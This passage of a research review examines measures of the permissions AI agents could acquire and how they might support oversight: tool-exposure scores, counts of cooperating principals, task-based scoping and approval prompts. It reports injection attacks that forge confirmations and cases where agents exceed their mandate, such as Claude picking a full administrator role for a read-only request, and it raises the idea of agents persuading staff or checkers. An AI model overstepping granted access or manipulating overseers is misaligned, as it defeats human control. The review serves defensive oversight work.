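Lower exposure was only loosely associated with fewer successful attacks. Matching tools by keyword cut the weighted exposure by 92% but stopped no attacks. The last two methods had very similar exposure, yet one let through a quarter of the attacks and the other let through none. An attack succeeded if the agent could see a particular tool at a particular moment, which an average over all tools and steps doesn't show. The weighted total is therefore a weak guide to whether a given attack will work, even in an experiment designed around it.

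Iyer and Babu repeated the comparison between the last two methods with seven language models. All seven called the dangerous tool in exactly 25% of attacks under the shortest-route method and in none under the other. These uniform results probably reflect the test more than the models. Where possible, the test software forced the model to choose a tool at every step, and the shortest-route method left very few to choose from.

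The protection also depends on who can confirm that an action is authorised. When Iyer and Babu let planted text forge the confirmation, their method admitted 25% of attacks, the same as the shortest-route method. They wrote all the tasks, weights and attacks themselves, and had not yet tested the method on anyone else's benchmark.

### How the three measures differ

| | Effective autonomy | Elastic least privilege | Weighted tool exposure |
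|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The greatest distance between two permissions, including those of agents it can influence | Permissions held above a baseline, by the minute | Tools visible at each step |
| Weights | 1 to 2, by the sensitivity of the resource | 1, 3 or 9, by the type of operation, times 1.5 or 3 as risky properties combine | 0, 1 or 4, by whether the effect is reversible and stays internal |
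| Who sets the weights | The organisation's security staff | The organisation's administrators | Whoever describes the tools |
| Does it follow chains? | Yes, from agent to agent | No, but helpers share a budget | No |
| Evidence | One worked example | One simulation with illustrative settings | 182 simulated tasks, and 80 of them repeated with seven models |

Unlike POWER, which averages over the goals an agent might have, all three depend on a prior judgment of which permissions are dangerous. They differ in how much more dangerous they rate one permission than another. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a fourth set of weights, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or another person.

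An organisation could change which of two agents looks riskier by choosing a different measure. Suppose one agent can only make payments from a single account, and another can only read ten documents. The first scores 27 and the second 10 by *Ajar*'s weights, and they score 4 and 0 by Iyer and Babu's. Under elastic least privilege, a payment would presumably count as a write, so the order would reverse, with 3 for the first agent and 10 for the second before any multiplier. Parisel's measure also ranks the second agent higher. The first scores 0 because it has only one permission, and the second scores more than 0 because its documents are separate resources.

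People also disagree about how to apply the same weights. To study whether agents choose needlessly powerful tools, Parkinson and colleagues labelled thousands of tools as read, write or administer, using a language model for the first draft of the labels. An independent rater then labelled 150 of the tools and agreed with the study's labels on 82% of them. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the study's label was "write" and the rater's was "administer". Under the elastic scheme's suggested weights, changing the label from "write" to "administer" would triple a tool's weight.

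Rough cost labels may be enough to steer an agent. Parkinson and colleagues showed two small models a cost from 1 to 10 for each tool. This reduced premature use of powerful tools, and most of the reduction remained when 30% of the costs were replaced with random numbers. Showing response times instead of costs gave no reduction, so the models were responding to information about privilege and not merely to extra text. This is the closest test of elastic least privilege so far, but it covers only showing agents a cost. The agents had no budget, and nothing stopped them from using a high-cost tool.

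*Ajar* provides better evidence that a weighted score can reveal something other tests miss. Sharma and colleagues measured defences that decide which of an agent's requests to allow. They gave each defence many requests that a task did not need and calculated the weighted share it would have allowed. Two of the five defences had shares within 0.009 of each other, but the agents they protected differed by 37 percentage points in how many tasks they completed. Agents completed more tasks under the stricter of the two, so a low score need not mean a less useful agent. Like the elastic scheme, however, *Ajar* doesn't follow chains of permissions.

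The term "blast radius" has been used for two different measures, so two companies could both report a small blast radius and mean quite different things. Parisel uses it for the distance between two permissions. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, uses it for the set of resources an agent could still affect. Each resource has a danger score from 0 to 1 and leaves the set once its score exceeds what remains of the agent's budget. Muruaga proved that this set never grows when one agent delegates to another, because the second agent receives no more than the first had and inherits whatever the first has already spent. Effective autonomy, by contrast, can only grow as agents gain ways to influence one another.

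### Counting who must act together

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) applied a measure of this kind to 13 configurations of three coding agents that people use: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. For each of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace, they worked out which groups of principals could bring it about. The principals included the main agent, its user, any model that reviews its requests and any helper agents.

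Snyder's count of cooperating principals applied to obtaining a right. Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to outcomes, and calculated three figures:

- *System authority* is the share of the 599 outcomes that the principals can bring about at all.
- *Authority separation* is the smallest number of principals who must act together, averaged over the possible outcomes.
- *Principal authority* gives a principal 1 for an outcome it can cause alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, 1/3 if it needs two, and so on, averaged over all 599.

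When Codex must ask its user for approval, it can cause 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user's help. Its principal authority is (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764.

| Configuration | Possible outcomes | Authority separation | Main agent's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, with user approval | 597 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, building mode | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
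| OpenCode, planning mode | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini CLI, default with a model as reviewer | 552 | 2.837 | 0.338 |

Full access raises the share of possible outcomes that Codex can cause alone from 53% to 100%, although the number of possible outcomes is nearly the same in its two settings, at 597 and 599. OpenCode's planning mode blocks the agent's ordinary editing tool but changes neither the number of possible outcomes nor the share the agent can cause alone, because the agent can still edit files through the command line. Gemini's planning mode removes the command line, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76. These results are good evidence that an agent's settings can be a poor guide to its authority.

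Adding agents doesn't necessarily add checks. A helper that Codex starts has the same permissions as the main agent, so it also scores 0.764, and the main agent's score stays the same. A reviewer whose consent is required does lower the main agent's score, but Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as a full participant, including one who approves everything. They also weight all 599 outcomes equally, so reading one credentials file counts as much as any other outcome.

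The figures depend on whether Chen and colleagues found every route to an outcome. A missed route could only add to what the principals can do or reduce how many must cooperate. The figure for system authority is therefore a lower bound, and the number of principals needed for any one outcome is an upper bound. An individual principal's score is neither, since a missed route might let the agent act alone and make its reviewer unnecessary.

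## Could such measures help people oversee AI agents?

Measuring the permissions an agent could acquire helps with oversight only if it changes someone's decisions. Published guidance and proposals suggest it might do so in five tasks: deciding whether to deploy an agent, approving a new permission, limiting which permissions it may hold together, reviewing it again after a change, and choosing which agents people should watch most closely. Official bodies already give advice on all five, but most of it concerns the permissions an agent holds, not those it could acquire.

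### What governments and laboratories recommend

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on research priorities in AI safety grew out of an international meeting in May that year. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say that an agent should have only the permissions its current task needs, and that any further access should require explicit authorisation, even if the agent was given broad permissions at deployment.

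This rule clearly covers an agent that asks for a new role, but it is less clear whether it covers chains of existing permissions. In the graph of four principals, A can reach C through B without any new grant, so someone has to decide whether approving A's right to act as B also meant approving everything A can reach through B. Bengio and colleagues list privilege escalation through tools and other agents as a hazard, which suggests that they want the rule to cover chains, but their section on least privilege doesn't include a way to measure these chains.

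Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States give more specific advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They say that agents should never change their own privileges, and should delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what. Such records would supply some of the arrows a permission graph needs. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive.

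NIST is still gathering views. Booth and colleagues asked what should happen when an agent gains new tools, including how to judge the sensitivity of data it could then combine, but they did not propose a measure. Their paper received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*), and NCCoE has released a summary of the comments.

AI companies also publish advice on least privilege, which Bengio and colleagues collected. OpenAI recommends ruling out some actions entirely and asking a person to reauthorise others. Google wants an agent's permissions to follow its task and the user's current intent. Alibaba, Cisco and Okta have worked on a way to pass authority securely along a chain of agents. None of the collected practices measures what an agent could reach, but the collection does not survey the companies' safety frameworks, which may include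 such a measure.

Some of the companies' engineers do consider what else a permission would let an agent do. Many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, create a rule that lets it run any Python program without asking. Such a program can do almost anything the user can, so a newer setting called auto mode ignores the rule (Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). Auto mode identifies such rules from a hand-written list that Anthropic admits is incomplete.

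### Before deployment and after a change

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend deploying agents in phases, with more access at each phase if the previous one went well. A reviewer could use a permission graph to see which further permissions each expansion would let the agent acquire. The agencies don't suggest using such a graph, but one of their examples shows why it might help.

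In the example, an organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents gradually start relying on the agent. An intruder then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent had permission to do these things.

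An ordinary list would have shown that the agent had too much access, but not that a tool everyone considered low-risk led to the payment system. A graph could have shown this if it included the tool.

The agencies also advise organisations to log changes in privileges, audit them regularly and check authorisation at every request. Bengio and colleagues add that an agent should have to prove its identity again when its underlying model changes. They also cite Chinese industry guidance that calls for periodic reviews of permissions.

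A new right for C can extend what A can reach, so an organisation that measures reach would need to recalculate it after any change to the graph, not only after changes to A's own permissions. Parisel's year of Azure snapshots shows that an organisation can collect the necessary data repeatedly, but Parisel did not test whether frequent checks prevent incidents.

### Asking a person to approve

Explicit authorisation usually means somebody reads and approves a request. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

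If 97 out of 100 requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97, so these figures alone don't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used the agent for coding work without knowing what the study measured. At one point in each session, the software replaced an ordinary permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode, in which a language model rather than the user checks risky actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

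The testers also became less careful over time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had no code of their own to protect, and Anthropic was arguing for a feature of its own product. But even if real users rejected three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them. Approval is therefore a weak safeguard when an agent asks for it often.

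Human oversight may be even weaker for permissions that are dangerous only because they lead to other permissions. The testers failed to stop visibly dangerous commands, whereas the right to act as D looks like any other permission until someone checks what D can do. A prompt could state the consequence, for instance that the new permission would let three other principals use all of D's permissions. An organisation could also approve harmless grants automatically and interrupt people only for those that open new routes to other permissions.

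Some indirect evidence supports asking people about fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests, though they may reject plans for being poor rather than dangerous. The testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so reducing the number of prompts would not be enough. The experiment did not test whether information about reach would make people more careful.

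In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode stopped it. A permission graph would also have clearly shown that the role granted much more access than requested.

But a graph can't show whether somebody has consented. In an earlier test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to tidy up some code, for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

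### Limiting permissions by task

Organisations can also avoid many approvals by giving an agent only the permissions each task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this in an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions. A language model wrote 600 tasks and labelled each with the permissions it required. Independent experts who repeated the labelling closely agreed with the model's labels.

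Noyan combined three kinds of limit:

1. Each department has a fixed list of permissions that its agents may hold.
2. A small language model, trained on 500 of the tasks, reads a task's description and predicts which permissions it needs.
3. Three rules forbid particular combinations. One, for example, stops most departments' agents from both reading the database and sending requests to websites.

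Each of the 15 permissions has a weight of 3, 2 or 1, depending on its risk, and the weights total 31. Noyan measured how much of this total the limits removed on the remaining 100 tasks, compared with an agent that holds all 15 permissions.

| Limits applied | Weight removed | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Department lists | 27.9% | 2% |
| Predictions from the task | 84.2% | 21% |
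| Both | 84.4% | 23% |
| Both, plus the three rules | 84.4% | 23% |

Task-based limits removed about three times as much as department-based limits. This is a good reason to prefer them for agents, whose tasks usually arrive as text that a program can read. But about a fifth of the tasks needed further permission to go ahead. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for practical use, which included a failure rate below 10%. No version of the system met the whole standard.

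The tasks were also all legitimate. Noyan has not yet tested whether an attacker who can influence a task's description could get the model to grant more permissions. The system also doesn't deal with agents that expand their access over several steps. The 84.4% is therefore a reduction in the permissions agents hold, and the permissions they could acquire might fall by much less. If one of the remaining permissions let an agent take on an administrator's role, the agent could regain everything the system had removed.

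### Forbidding combinations

The three rules had no effect in the table because the predictions never included a forbidden combination. To see whether the rules would help if the predictions failed, Noyan removed the second limit and applied the rules to the departments' full lists. In three departments, the rules removed between 11.5% and 13.6% of the weight, but they also blocked 6%, 22% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. The other three departments had no forbidden combinations on their lists, so nothing changed.

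Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both permissions in the forbidden pair. The rules blocked these tasks because the department's list happened to contain both. A limit on acquirable permissions could have the same fault, since it would restrict an agent because of routes its task never uses.

Noyan suggests waiting until an agent has used one permission and then blocking the other. This would avoid most of the unnecessary failures, but the agent would keep both credentials, and an intruder who got around the check could use them. Noyan has not tested this version. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes a similar restriction based on what an agent has held during a session, but leaves open how well it would work in practice. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation, say the two main unsolved problems are limiting what agents can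 accumulate and enforcing rules while they work.

### Choosing which agents to watch

The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that companies and other groups that wrote to NIST about securing agents repeatedly asked for human oversight that varies with risk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest sorting actions by their likely impact and whether they can be reversed. Several agents would have to agree on an action with moderate stakes, and a person would also have to approve one with high stakes.

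While this approach sorts actions as they arise, a measure of reach could sort agents beforehand. Suppose an organisation has two assistants that manage calendars, but one can also act as the account that deploys the organisation's software. If the organisation has time to monitor only one closely, it should probably choose the assistant with the extra access, even if that assistant has never used it.

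The Heat-ray study suggests that this works only in a fairly tidy organisation, since machines hardly differed in reach until Dunagan and colleagues had removed many arrows from the graph. Reach also doesn't indicate how an agent will behave, so ranking agents by reach alone would miss differences like those between Claude models in Anthropic's sandbox tests.

### Power outside the permission system

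Money, knowledge and persuasion can all give an agent power that a permission graph doesn't record. The graph might show that an agent is allowed to pay invoices, but not that it could use the money to rent computers from another company. It also doesn't show what an agent remembers from files it can no longer open, or whether it could talk an employee into helping.

Anthropic's auto mode shows its checker the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead the checker to approve something dangerous. In tests, the checker did worse when it also saw the agent's explanations and tool outputs. Anthropic thinks this was partly because the explanations influenced its decisions, though the longer text may also have made the task harder.

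Counting the people who must cooperate captures a little of this. Chen and colleagues' score of 0.764 for Codex assumes that the user's approval is a real obstacle. If users approved everything, a more realistic score would be 597/599, or 0.997. Claude Code's approval rates suggest that 0.997 may often be closer to the truth.

Permission graphs can help an organisation limit what an agent does through its computer systems. If an agent persuades an administrator to give it a new role, the role appears in the graph at the next check, and the organisation can withdraw it. But if the agent persuades an employee to send money or publish a document, the graph stays the same because no permission has changed. The organisation needs other safeguards against this kind of influence.

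### When people aim for the score

Any score that affects a decision gives people a reason to improve the score itself. In Noyan's results, for example, someone who looked only at the weight removed would have chosen the worse system. When Noyan dropped the departments' exemptions from the rules on forbidden combinations, the weight removed rose from 84.4% to 85.0%, but the share of tasks that lost a necessary permission also rose, from 23% to 28%.

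This happens because removing any permission raises the score, even if the task needs it. An agent with no permissions would score 100%. A system that granted exactly what each task needed would score at most about 86%. The predictions left each task with permissions that weighed 4.89 on average, of which 0.53 was unnecessary. Tasks therefore needed at least 4.36 on average, which leaves at most 26.64 of the 31 to remove. Any higher score would mean that some tasks had lost permissions they needed.

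A count of acquirable permissions is easy to manipulate. An administrator could lower it by merging ten narrow permissions into one broad one. A developer could move a dangerous permission from the agent to a tool that has its own credentials, which might lower the count without reducing the effects the agent can have.

To address the first problem, Noyan proposes reading the score together with the share of failed tasks. Keeping a record of the paths behind a score also helps, because an auditor can then check whether a particular route to the payroll database is still open, however the permissions are divided up. Neither precaution helps if the graph omits a tool. A low score can then give false assurance, so an organisation that relies on one also needs to know which systems the graph covers.

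### The cost of tight limits

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* argues that users who keep running into narrow limits will approve broad access to get on with their work. Under Noyan's system, someone who gave an agent 20 tasks a day would have to deal with four or five missing permissions.

The behavior of Claude Code's users is largely consistent with this argument. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission prompts or told the agent not to ask again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off. These figures don't prove that frustration was the cause, but one customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted auto mode because its engineers, tired of the prompts, were bypassing the checks.

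It may help to require more confidence before granting dangerous permissions than harmless ones. Noyan compared a version that did this with one that required the same confidence for every permission.

| Confidence required | Average weight of unnecessary permissions | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every permission | 0.65 | 22% |
| 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4, depending on risk | 0.53 | 21% |
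| 0.8 for every permission | 0.42 | 27% |

The version that varied with risk did slightly better than the lenient version on both measures, and blocked fewer tasks than the strict one. The differences are small, and Noyan judged each permission by its own risk, not by the further permissions it could lead to. But a permission graph could support the same approach. An organisation could grant ordinary permissions freely and be strict only about those that open new routes to other permissions, such as the right to act as D.

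### Who decides what is dangerous

A plain count of permissions treats permission to read a lunch menu and permission to transfer money as equal. Weights can correct this, but someone has to choose them, and *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* acknowledges that its costs are "not an objective measure" of privilege.

Even reasonable weights can produce odd results. In Noyan's system, the four most dangerous permissions have a weight of 3 each, which totals 12, and the eight moderately dangerous permissions have a weight of 2 each, which totals 16. Removing all eight therefore improves the score more than removing the four most dangerous. With weights of 9, 3 and 1, the totals would be 36 and 24, so removing the four most dangerous would improve the score more.

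No choice of weights helps if one permission covers both harmless and dangerous uses. In Noyan's test, permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the unnecessary weight that remained. That permission covers both public figures and confidential records, so Noyan recommends splitting it before trying to improve the predictions.

An organisation can list its few most important resources and check whether each agent has a path to any of them, instead of giving those resources weights. TAC and BloodHound already allow this for cloud accounts. Someone still has to decide what belongs on the list, but colleagues can more easily question why the payroll database is missing from it than why the database has a weight of 3 when it should have 9.
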